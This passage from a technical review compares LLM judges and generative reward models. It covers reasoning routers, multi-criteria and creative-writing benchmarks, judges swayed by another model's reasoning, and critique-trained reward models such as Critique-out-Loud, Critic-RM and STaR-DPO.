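If written reasoning helps on some pairs but not on others, the judge should use it selectively. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, RACER, to decide for each pair whether the judge should reason. RACER decides before the judge has produced anything, whereas the model of Wu, Zhang and colleagues gives a first verdict and then reasons if its confidence in that verdict is low.

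It works from the text alone. An embedding model turns the prompt and the two answers into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns these into a probability of switching reasoning on. To train the network, Zhang and colleagues ran the judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs, half of them from a general preference collection and half from mathematics and code. For each pair they recorded whether each mode matched the label and how many tokens it used. The router then learns to maximise

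expected accuracy − λ × expected cost

Compute is measured relative to a judgement without reasoning, which counts as 1. Training adjusts λ, the penalty per unit of compute, to keep the average within a budget. Suppose λ is 0.05 and reasoning about a pair would use 4 units. The three extra units add a penalty of 0.15, so the router should switch reasoning on only if the predicted chance of a correct verdict rises by more than 15 percentage points. A rise from 60 to 80 percent would qualify, but a rise from 90 to 95 percent wouldn't. The objective also rewards some randomness, so the router sometimes picks either mode when a pair is close to this threshold.

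A router tuned to one mix of prompts may overspend or choose badly on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore train it for a mix somewhat worse than the one they have, by giving each training example two weights:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average correctness − correctness of this verdict) / τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((cost of this verdict − average cost) / τ)

Correctness is 1 or 0, so at τ = 1 a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one. Verdicts that use more of the budget also count more. A smaller τ puts more weight on bad outcomes. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained the router on safety prompts that used little of the budget, then gave it prompts that used more. The version that weighted verdicts by budget use stayed within the budget, at some loss of accuracy, while the versions without this weighting risked exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the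 best routing policy is unique and that training approaches it at a steady rate, though for a neural network the proof needs further assumptions.

With a budget of 4, the router averaged 72.2 percent accuracy across the three test sets with the 1.7B judge, 85.8 percent with the 4B judge and 90.0 percent with the 8B judge. The best competing router scored about one point lower with the two larger judges and 0.6 points lower with the smallest. In another test with the 4B judge, raising the budget from 2 to 3 increased accuracy from 85.5 to 86.7 percent, and raising it to 4 did not increase accuracy further.

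The results on pairs that resemble the training data are more informative. On these pairs, the router matched and often beat a judge that always reasons, using about half the compute. It can only beat that judge if reasoning turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones, so such cases are common enough to matter. The router also beat one that chose at random but used reasoning equally often, so the text of a pair gives some indication of whether reasoning will help.

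### Human judgements of separate criteria

Most of the labels so far record which answer is correct or follows a rule. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgements instead. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers to questions about images, judging one criterion at a time, such as factuality, clarity or conciseness. Three students judged each case, and the dataset includes only cases where all three agreed, or where two agreed and the third called a tie. The pairs cover open-ended tasks, such as describing a picture, and reasoning problems. For each reasoning problem, both answers are right or both are wrong, so solving it doesn't reveal which answer people preferred.

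The prompt requires every judge to write a detailed justification before its verdict. A judge in non-thinking mode therefore still writes an explanation, and the comparison measures the effect of adding a long chain of thought to it. InternVL3.5 uses the same weights in both modes. For Qwen3-VL, Xiong and colleagues compared two separately trained variants, so differences in training may account for some of the result.

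Both 8B judges improved with thinking. InternVL3.5-8B rose from 59.1 to 61.0 percent on open-ended tasks and from 62.0 to 65.9 percent on reasoning problems. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6 points on open-ended tasks and 14 on reasoning problems. The clearest change was on pairs where one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another. On open-ended tasks, InternVL3.5-8B favoured different answers on different criteria for 62 percent of these pairs with thinking, against 45 percent without.

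The larger judges gained little from written reasoning. InternVL3.5-38B lost 0.3 points on open-ended tasks and 1.6 on reasoning problems, while Qwen3-VL-32B lost 0.6 on open-ended tasks and gained 2.5 on reasoning problems. Each change amounts to about a dozen judgements at most, so these differences are hard to distinguish from chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models can already apply a criterion and so have little to gain from written reasoning.

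Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it a better judge either. Xiong and colleagues also tested three 7B models whose mathematics and chart skills GRPO had improved. On reasoning problems, these models were less able to recognise that different criteria favoured different answers.

Another of their experiments shows how written text can distort later judgements. They asked four proprietary models to judge all the criteria in one response instead of one at a time. On open-ended tasks, all four then gave fewer split verdicts, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 66 to 39 percent. One prompt asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket. When o4-mini judged the criteria separately, it preferred the first answer for completeness, because that answer gave one decade, and the second for factuality, because the first had invented "period attire". When it judged them together, it discussed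 the age bracket under both criteria and chose the first answer both times. The effect on accuracy was mixed, with GPT-5 becoming slightly more accurate. Still, an explanation that starts with one strong point could sway a general preference judgement in the same way.

### Creative writing

Fiction offers even less to check. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a test from pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt, with upvotes as the preference label. They required at least ten upvotes for each story and a clear difference in upvotes within each pair. The winning story had to be posted later than the other, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

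One generative reward model was trained to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and another to write an explanation first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1. The first agreed with the votes on 78 percent of pairs, about as often as the best scalar reward model, and the second on 72 percent. The gap narrowed as model size increased, because models without explanations did about equally well at every size, while those with explanations improved with size, reaching 74 percent.

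The model that wrote out its reasoning therefore scored four to six points lower, but the two models do not share weights, so the gap could have come from its training or from writing out the reasoning. The peer-reviewed version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 itself agrees with the votes on only 70 percent of pairs. If GPT-4.1 wrote its explanations without knowing which story had won, many of them must have argued for the loser, and the reward model learned from judgments less reliable than its own training labels. If GPT-4.1 did know, the explanations may have leaked the label. GPT-4.1 also wrote only one explanation per pair, so the noise could not be reduced by averaging.

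Fein and colleagues blame the "textual noise" that explicit reasoning adds when a model judges stories. They looked for features of explanations that went with correct verdicts, using judges with no special training. Verdicts were correct 14.8 percent more often when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features made little difference. All of these judges were told to explain their verdicts, so their results (73 percent for the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet) don't show whether explaining helped.

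Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the upvotes they use as labels depend on humour, timing and an author's reputation as well as quality. Their best reward model scored close to chance on several other tests of writing quality, most of which compare edited or machine-written drafts, so the result may partly reflect the tastes of one online community.

*Beyond Correctness* seems to point the other way. It presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, labelled by people and matched for accuracy and length. Generative reward models that reason before choosing scored 81.8 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for the usual scalar reward models and 53.9 percent for judges without special training. However, the models and their training data differ, so the 29-point gap between the generative and scalar models can't be credited to the reasoning. *LitBench* has the closer comparison,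 since both of its generative models were trained on the same stories. But it is only one experiment with one teacher, and it doesn't establish that reasoning about fiction is harmful in general.

### When the judge reads the answering model's reasoning

The judges discussed so far wrote their own reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested judges that read reasoning written by another model. That model answered questions after a chain of thought, and ten judges assessed whether each answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the chain of thought as well. Each judge's weights and the answer were the same both times. Unlike an explanation by the judge, the chain of thought supports a single answer and comes from the model that gave it.

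The written reasoning was highly persuasive to weaker judges. Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 23 percent of factual questions from the Natural Questions collection. When judging its own answers, it accepted half of the wrong ones without seeing the reasoning and 86 percent after seeing it. GLM-4-Z1-32B accepted 19 percent of wrong answers without the reasoning and 57 percent with it.

Stronger judges could use the reasoning to find mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 23 percent with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 29 to 8 percent. GPT-4o hardly changed. But Claude also rejected more correct answers, 44 percent with the reasoning compared with 9 percent without it. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8 to 84.0 percent, largely because most of the answers in this test were wrong.

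The opposite imbalance, where most answers are right, can make a judge look accurate even when the reasoning persuades it to accept wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94 percent of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94 percent. Reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but the model then accepted 99 percent of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones.

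When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which writes better, all the judges, even the strong ones, accepted wrong answers more often after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer. Replacing those facts with false ones strengthened the effect. The judges were therefore responding both to how smoothly the text read and to whether it was true.

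### Accuracy by task type and model size

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the added reasoning. An asterisk marks a comparison between separately trained models.

| Task | Study | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 7B to 8B | 32B to 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Jayarao and colleagues | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 | – | – |
| Easy chat | Jayarao and colleagues | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 | – | – |
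| Hard chat | Jayarao and colleagues | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | – | – |
| Safety | Jayarao and colleagues | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 | – | – |
| Reasoning about images, InternVL3.5 | Xiong and colleagues | – | – | – | 62.0 → 65.9 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Reasoning about images, Qwen3-VL* | Xiong and colleagues | – | – | – | 56.9 → 70.7 | 71.4 → 73.9 |
| Open-ended image tasks, InternVL3.5 | Xiong and colleagues | – | – | – | 59.1 → 61.0 | 65.4 → 65.1 |
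| Open-ended image tasks, Qwen3-VL* | Xiong and colleagues | – | – | – | 54.2 → 60.6 | 65.5 → 64.9 |
| Creative writing* | Fein and colleagues | – | – | – | 78 → 72 | – |

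## Reward models trained on explanations prepared in advance

Most of the judges discussed so far had no training on preference labels. *LitBench*'s generative reward models did, and the one that imitated GPT-4.1's explanations did worse than the one that answered immediately. But in earlier work from 2024, research groups at Cohere, Databricks and Meta each prepared explanations before training and reported that scalar reward models became more accurate when they read an explanation before scoring. Each explanation covers a single answer, and its writer sees neither the other answer nor the preference label.

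### A teacher's explanation as extra input

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) made the simplest change by adding a teacher's explanation to the end of each answer and training an ordinary scalar model on the longer text. Each of the 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers was judged by one human annotator, who also rated how much better the preferred answer was. In 87 percent of cases, the rating was only "slightly" better. They trained the model using the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, which required a larger gap between the scores when the preference was strong.

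The teacher was instructed to write one short paragraph about the answer's helpfulness and correctness. In one example, the preferred answer lists uses for a paperclip. Five of the six teachers called it too obvious or too thin, while the sixth, Command R+, called it creative. Such a paragraph doesn't show which answer was preferred, so the scorer has to learn how much weight to give the teacher's praise and complaints. The same teacher also explains the answers in the test set, so the finished reward model can't score anything without the teacher.

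Ye and colleagues tried all six teachers with three starting models. The table gives the accuracy of each resulting reward model on RewardBench, in percent, as a plain average of the four sections:

| Writer of the explanations | Llama 2 7B, base model | Command 35B, base model | Command R 35B, already trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
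| Command R (35B) | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ (103B) | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Explanations from better teachers generally helped more. With the two base models, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations raised the average by 8.3 and 11.5 points. (Ye and colleagues report gains of 16 and 14 points, more than their section results imply when weighted equally.) The weakest teacher, Llama 2 7B Chat, lowered the accuracy of the smaller base model. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's advantage may come from the GPT-4 labels in RewardBench's harder chat section.

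With Command R as the starting model, every teacher except GPT-4 Turbo made the reward model worse. Ye and colleagues point out that Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data, which left less for the explanations to add. That would explain a small gain, but not a loss of up to eight points. Perhaps the reward model learned to rely on explanations that were less accurate than its own predictions.

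The averages obscure poor results on the easy chat pairs, where 20 of the 21 reward models scored below 40 percent, meaning they chose the weaker answer more often than the better one. This problem disappeared with more training data, so the table compares reward models at a very early stage of learning. Results were equally poor on PandaLM, a second test set labeled by three human annotators. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations raised the larger base model's score there from 37 to 51 percent but lowered Command R's from 63 to 51. No model that read explanations exceeded 55 percent.

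The data efficiency experiment used 5,000 to 200,000 pairs and started from the 35B base model. With explanations by Command R+, 5,000 pairs were as effective as about 90,000 pairs without explanations. With explanations by Command R or Llama 2 70B, 5,000 pairs were as effective as about 62,000, and with GPT-4 Turbo's, they were more effective than 200,000. This last result is apparently the basis for the claim that one pair with good explanations can be as effective as 40 ordinary pairs.

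At 200,000 pairs, the reward models with and without Command R+'s explanations were about equally accurate overall. This is consistent with explanations mainly reducing the number of labels needed. But the model with explanations also receives Command R+'s assessment of every test answer. Learning to recognise a favourable assessment probably takes far fewer labels than learning to judge answers, so any reduction may have little to do with the reasons given in the explanations.

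In early trials, a few human-written explanations improved accuracy slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo's did. *EnGRICH* (2026) has since used human critiques to train generative reward models.

### Training the reward model to write its own explanations

Ankner and colleagues removed the need for a teacher after training. For their Critique-out-Loud models, they took prompts from two public collections and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then chose the better answer, and in a separate request wrote a detailed explanation of what was right and wrong with each one. No human preferences entered the training data. The training has three steps:

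1. The language model learns to write explanations by imitating the teacher's.
2. It writes a new explanation for every answer in the training set, and these replace the teacher's.
3. It receives an additional output layer for the score, and trains on the new explanations and the preference labels together.

The third step uses a joint loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) − λ × [log p(c⁺ | x, y⁺) + log p(c⁻ | x, y⁻)]

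Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the model's own explanations of them. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with a scorer that also takes the explanation as input. The second term rewards the model for giving a high probability p to the explanations it wrote in step 2. This is meant to preserve its ability to write, which training on the score alone could damage, and to keep it from overfitting to the labels. The best value of λ was 1.25 for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model.

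Ankner and colleagues compared reward models that write explanations with classic scalar models trained from the same base model on the same labels. They searched for the best learning rate for both kinds of model and trained each with two random seeds. On RewardBench, the models that wrote explanations scored 4.65 points higher at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B, with gains in every section.

Another test used best-of-16 selection on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers per prompt, the reward model picked one, and the 405B model compared it with an answer by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Explanations raised the win rate by 1.84 points with the 8B reward model and 0.89 points with the 70B one, although the 70B one had gained more on RewardBench. The 405B model also produced the training labels and the teacher explanations, so the result shows that explanations helped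 the reward models learn its preferences, which may differ from people's.

Because the model samples its explanations, it can write several for one answer and average the resulting scores. Averaging over 16 explanations helped only in RewardBench's reasoning section, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model, and it did not help best-of-16 selection. Even in the reasoning section, averaging helped consistently only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, the 8B model's accuracy fell when it averaged more than eight explanations. Averaging should have helped more if random variation between explanations caused many of the errors, so the model probably repeats the same mistakes in most of its explanations of an answer.

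One of Ankner and colleagues' examples raises doubts about how much the scores depend on the explanation's claims. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The preferred answer, −2, is correct, and the rejected answer is −1. The 8B model's explanation of the rejected answer wrongly gives −1 as the only valid solution. The model still scored the correct answer higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. The Bradley-Terry probability for this gap is only 0.504, so the ranking may be luck, but the explanation's endorsement of −1 clearly wasn't decisive.

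### The mismatch between training and use

Step 2 replaces the teacher's explanations with the model's own before training the scorer, even though the teacher's are better. Ankner and colleagues tested the effect of skipping this step and using the teacher's explanations throughout training. At test time, these models still had to write their own. Compared with the full method, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B, and the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, respectively.

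Subtracting these losses from the original gains shows how each version compares with the classic model, in percentage points:

| Explanations used to train the scorer | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16, 8B | Best-of-16, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| The teacher's | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

With teacher explanations, the 8B model was slightly worse on RewardBench than a model without explanations. The 70B model kept about half its gain there, but both sizes did worse than the classic model in best-of-16 selection.

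The likely cause is that the scorer learned to give explanations more weight than the accuracy of its own explanations justified. Suppose, for illustration, that a scorer's own reading of two answers identifies the better one on 75 percent of pairs, and the teacher's explanations do so on 95 percent. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each source is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 1.10 for the reading and 2.94 for the explanations. The scorer therefore follows the explanations whenever the two disagree.

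After training, the model has to write the explanations itself, and these are right on only 70 percent of pairs. The scorer still gives them a weight of 2.94, so its accuracy is 70 percent, five points lower than if it had ignored them. A scorer trained on the model's own explanations would give them a weight of 0.85, follow its own reading when the two clues disagree, and score 75 percent. The explanations add no accuracy in this example even with the correct weights, because each clue's reliability is the same on every pair. Real clues are more reliable on some pairs than on others, so a well-trained scorer can follow the explanation where its own reading is uncertain and ignore it elsewhere.

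Ye and colleagues avoided this mismatch because the same teacher wrote the explanations their scorers used in training and at test time.

Some of the accuracy lost in the ablation could come from worse explanations rather than the mismatch, because the joint loss also trains the model to write explanations, and the two versions were trained to write from different text in the last step. Replacing the explanations once also leaves some mismatch, because the model keeps changing during step 3, so some later methods sample new explanations at every step.

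### Selecting explanations that agree with the label

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did not use a teacher in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their method, Critic-RM, starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which can already write usable explanations. Most of the preference labels came from people, but the mathematics labels recorded whether a solution was correct, and some of the safety data was synthetic.

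For each answer, the model writes ten explanations, each with a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues average the grades and keep a pair of answers only if the preferred answer has the higher average. For example, they keep a pair if the preferred answer averages 7.2 and the rejected one 6.8, but drop it and all its explanations if the averages are reversed.

They then reduce the ten explanations of each remaining answer to two, by either summarising or ranking. In the summarising version, the model reads all ten and writes two new explanations that combine their most common and reasonable points. In the ranking version, it grades the explanations themselves and keeps the best two.

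Writing and scoring need different amounts of training. The writer benefits from seeing varied explanations over several passes through the data, but a scorer tends to overfit after more than one pass. Critic-RM therefore changes the balance between the two losses over time:

loss = λ(t) × writing loss + (1 − λ(t)) × preference loss

During the first pass, λ is 1, so the model is trained only to write explanations. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, which shifts weight from the writing loss to the scoring loss. Keeping λ constant or training the scorer first lowered accuracy. A third pass brought no further improvement.

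On RewardBench, the summarising version scored 89.6 percent and the ranking version 90.5 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for a plain scalar model trained from the same starting model on the same preference data. These are gains of 3.2 and 4.1 points. In the reported gain of "3.7%–7.3%", the lower figure is the 3.2-point gain expressed as a percentage of the scalar model's score. The higher figure comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a judge without any of this training, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added.

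The ablations support both the filter and the refinement. Accuracy dropped without the filter, especially on hard chat pairs, and leaving out the summarising or ranking also lowered it. But the filter also removes pairs that are confusing for the starting model or have doubtful labels, which could help any reward model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in the first version of the paper that removing noisy pairs also improves the standard reward model, but the published version leaves this sentence out.

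The filter should also bring back some of the mismatch. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as an untrained judge, is right on 84 percent of RewardBench pairs, but in the filtered training data its average grades agree with the label on every pair. The scorer is therefore trained on explanations that are more reliable than those it will read later. This may matter less because the scorer reads individual explanations, which can be wrong even when the average of ten grades is right. The writer also improves without a teacher, because it is trained on explanations that were filtered using the labels. On CriticBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct solutions from faulty ones, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) rose from 81 before training to 88 afterwards.

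Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision." The preferred answer describes a decision to extend a construction deadline, and the rejected one describes how a team fixed a software bug. The plain model and their re-creation of Critique-out-Loud both scored the bug story higher. The re-created model's explanations were about conciseness and detail, whereas Critic-RM's included the point that the bug story was about solving a problem instead of making a decision. Critic-RM gave the deadline story 0.97 and the bug story 0.07. Yu and colleagues chose this example, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a useful explanation has to identify the point that decides the comparison, even though the model writing it sees only one answer.

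### Where Critic-RM's gain comes from

Most of the improvement on RewardBench was in the safety section, where accuracy rose from 83.8 percent to 94.5 percent with summarising and 94.1 percent with ranking. Hard chat improved by 2.5 and 5.1 points respectively, reasoning improved by 0.9 and 2.6, and easy chat fell slightly. Safety accounts for more than three quarters of the net gain with summarising and 60 percent with ranking.

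The instructions for writing explanations may account for much of this. Yu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for chat, mathematics, code and safety. The safety instructions include the rule that a good answer should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, which is close to the rule behind RewardBench's safety labels. A plain scalar model has to learn this rule from preference labels. Jayarao and colleagues had similarly found that a rubric helped a judge more on safety than written reasoning did.

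The results for smaller amounts of data point in the same direction. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent. All models in it have the same starting model and training pairs, and the third and fourth columns show re-creations of the earlier methods:

| Share of the training pairs | No explanations | Method of Ye and colleagues | Method of Ankner and colleagues | Critic-RM, summarising | Critic-RM, ranking |
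|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 81.5 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| 30 percent | 83.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| 50 percent | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| All | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

With a tenth of the data, both versions of Critic-RM beat the plain model trained on all of it. With more data, their advantage over the plain model shrinks from about six points to between three and four, while that of the two earlier methods shrinks from between four and five points to about one. In the safety section, at 10 percent of the data, the plain model scored 73.6 percent and the summarising version 91.0, a much larger gap than in any other section. Explanations therefore seem to replace labels, perhaps mainly by giving the model a written rule that it would otherwise need many labels to learn.

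Ankner and colleagues' method gained 5.84 points with a 70B base model and labels from the 405B model, but 1.2 in Yu and colleagues' re-creation (the last row), which used an instruction-tuned 70B model and mostly human labels. The gap could come from differences in the starting models, labels or data, and researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. The starting model may explain part of it, since Ye and colleagues also found smaller gains, or losses, when the starting model was already good at judging preferences.

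Safety rules can't explain all of Critic-RM's gain, because it also did better on other tests. On SHP, whose labels come from Reddit votes, the plain model scored 65.1 percent, the summarising version 67.9 and the ranking version 66.2. On QA Feedback, which uses answers to open-ended questions, they scored 58.3, 60.4 and 60.2. The gains were larger on CrossEval, which mostly tests reasoning, coding and tool use, and where the average scores were 70.1, 73.0 and 74.7. SHP and QA Feedback are the closest of these tests to ordinary human preference, and they showed gains of only one to three points. With 2,000 to 3,000 pairs in each test, the smallest of those gains could be chance.

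Critic-RM also relied less on the formatting shortcut in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. When Yu and colleagues gave the rejected answers the same format as the preferred ones, the plain model's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 80.3 to 76.9, while the summarising version's fell by 0.7 points and the ranking version's by 0.4. Without the shortcut, explanations raised accuracy by 6.1 points in the summarising version and 4.8 in the ranking version, more than on the original pairs. Averaging the scores from 32 explanations added another 0.9 points to the summarising version's overall result and 0.5 to the ranking version's, mostly in reasoning and safety.

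### Separating explanations from extra supervision

Ankner and colleagues' main comparison can't show that writing explanations caused the improvement. Their classic reward model learned from one label per pair. The model that wrote explanations learned from the same labels and from two detailed assessments per pair, written by the 405B model that had chosen the labels. These assessments contain much more information about the 405B model's preferences than a label does, and a reward model might benefit from training on them even if it wrote no explanations at test time.

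Training the scorer on the teacher's explanations is the closest the paper comes to separating the effect of extra supervision from the effect of the explanations themselves. Both versions of the model learned from the teacher's text, but at 8B only the one later trained on its own explanations beat the classic model, so the extra supervision was not enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, and the mismatch could have hidden some of its benefit. At 70B, the version with teacher explanations still beat the classic model by 2.81 points on RewardBench, which might be due to the supervision, the explanations or both.

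Ye and colleagues tried to rule out that their scorers merely copied the opinions of the teacher, Command R+. When they asked Command R+ to grade each test answer from 0 to 10, it ranked only 6.7 percent of the reasoning pairs correctly, while the 35B base model that read its explanations got 81.4 percent. But many of Command R+'s failures were ties, in which it gave both answers the same grade. If nearly all were ties, breaking them by coin toss would have raised its score to about 53 percent. When Command R+ wrote an explanation before grading, it produced fewer ties and scored 36.9 percent. The check mostly shows that whole-number grades are too coarse for this task. Asking Command R+ to choose between the answers, or using its probabilities for each grade, would have measured its opinion better.

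Another result from the same experiments is more informative because no outside model contributed knowledge. When a reward model that started from Command R was given explanations written by Command R, its average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 69.5 to 65.8 percent. The explanations had not been filtered, and Command R had not been trained to write them, so this shows only that a model's unimproved explanations can lower accuracy, at least after training on 5,000 pairs.

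Critic-RM provides the best evidence that explanations can help without a stronger teacher. The explanation writer and the scorer start from the same model, and the plain model used for comparison has the same preference data. The gain of 3.2 to 4.1 points on RewardBench therefore can't come from a teacher's knowledge. But the task-specific instructions are another form of supervision, and Yu and colleagues didn't test the method without them. A plain model trained only on the filtered pairs would show how much of the gain comes from cleaner data.

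None of the three groups reports testing a trained model with its explanations removed or swapped, so it is also unclear whether the gain comes from reading explanations or from training on them.

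## Generative reward models trained online on the correctness of their verdicts

Critic-RM and the other methods of 2024 finalized their explanations before training the scorer. In 2025, several groups instead let the reward model write new explanations throughout training, and rewarded it when its final verdict matched the preference label. They borrowed the idea from mathematics, where reinforcement learning on checkable answers had produced strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Verdicts about preferences can be checked in the same way, because a program can compare them with the labels.

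### One group of eight explanations

At each training step, the model samples a group of explanations with verdicts for each pair, GRPO updates it on their verdict rewards, and the updated model samples the next groups. Suppose the label is A, and five of eight sampled outputs end in "A". If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625. Before scaling, the advantages are:

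correct verdict: 1 − 0.625 = +0.375

wrong verdict: 0 − 0.625 = −0.625

The standard deviation of the eight rewards is 0.484, and dividing by it gives +0.77 and −1.29. Some groups use rewards of 1 and −1 instead, but the division produces the same two numbers.

Every word in an output gets the same advantage, including the words of any false statements in the five successful explanations. Over many groups, the advantages should roughly cancel out for phrases that appear equally often before right and wrong verdicts, while phrases that tend to lead to right verdicts become more common.

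This reward also encourages certainty. If 70 percent of annotators prefer answer A, a model that always chooses A earns 0.70 on average, while one that chooses A 70 percent of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.7. After training on the verdict reward, eight identical verdicts may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would agree with them.

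### Groups that teach nothing

When the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about judging from that group. With eight independent samples per group, this happens in only about 2 percent of groups when the model is right 62.5 percent of the time, but in about two thirds of groups when it is right 95 percent of the time (0.95⁸ = 0.66).

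The real share is probably higher, because accuracy varies between pairs. A model may be right nearly every time on easy pairs and wrong nearly every time on a few others, and both kinds of pair tend to produce uniform groups. A model that always gave the same verdict on a given pair would learn nothing, whatever its average accuracy. At 95 percent accuracy, groups of 16 would reduce the share of all-right groups to 44 percent, but they require twice as many explanations.

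### Sampling in rounds

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had already trained reward models on self-generated explanations, but they sampled the explanations in rounds instead of continuously. They adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a model learns from its own solutions that reach the right answer. In each round, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote explanations and verdicts for the training pairs. One version, STaR-SFT, then learned to imitate the explanations that had led to the right verdict. Another, STaR-DPO, used DPO to make an explanation with a right verdict more probable relative to one with a wrong verdict.

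For comparison, Mahan and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model that answers immediately, using the same starting model and the same pairs. They ran the experiment twice. UltraFeedback contains 61,000 pairs of general instructions, with labels from a language model, and UltraInteract covers mathematics, code and logic. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the training collection and on RewardBench:

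| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with explanation | 67.8 | 75 to 78 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Bradley-Terry | 73 to 74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Generative, immediate verdict | 73 to 74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

On familiar data, explanations did not improve accuracy on UltraFeedback and lowered it by about four points on UltraInteract. On unfamiliar data, STaR-DPO, which writes explanations, beat the model that answers immediately by 3 points when trained on UltraFeedback and by 16 when trained on UltraInteract. But the models with explanations took a majority vote over 32 samples, which added 3.8 points on RewardBench, apparently for the STaR-DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. If so, that model would have scored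 about 78 percent with a single explanation, no better than the model that answers immediately. Voting can't account for the 16-point gain, which is in mathematics and code, where a judge can check its work. On the other sections of RewardBench, STaR-DPO trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0 percent, three points below the untrained judge.

STaR-SFT, which trains the model to imitate its own successful explanations, scored 67.4 percent on UltraFeedback, which was no measurable improvement. The model improved only when training also used its unsuccessful explanations. Online GRPO uses both kinds too, because it assigns negative advantages to wrong verdicts, so some of its benefit may come from contrasting good and bad explanations rather than from using fresh samples.

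Mahan and colleagues also varied which model wrote the explanations that the judge was trained to imitate. A judge trained only on GPT-4's explanations scored 62.6 percent on UltraFeedback and 70.5 percent on RewardBench, lower than the untrained judge on both. When GPT-4 wrote only the first round and the judge then learned from its own explanations, the scores rose to 71.7 and 78.3 percent. Further rounds did not always help. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the first round, RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1 to 63.4 percent as the judge continued training on its own explanations.

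In another version, the writer of the explanations was told which answer had won. The resulting model matched STaR-DPO on held-out training data but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too unlike what the model would write itself. Label leakage could also have contributed, since an explanation written with the winner given doesn't need to show how to find it.

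### DeepSeek-GRM and the value of online training

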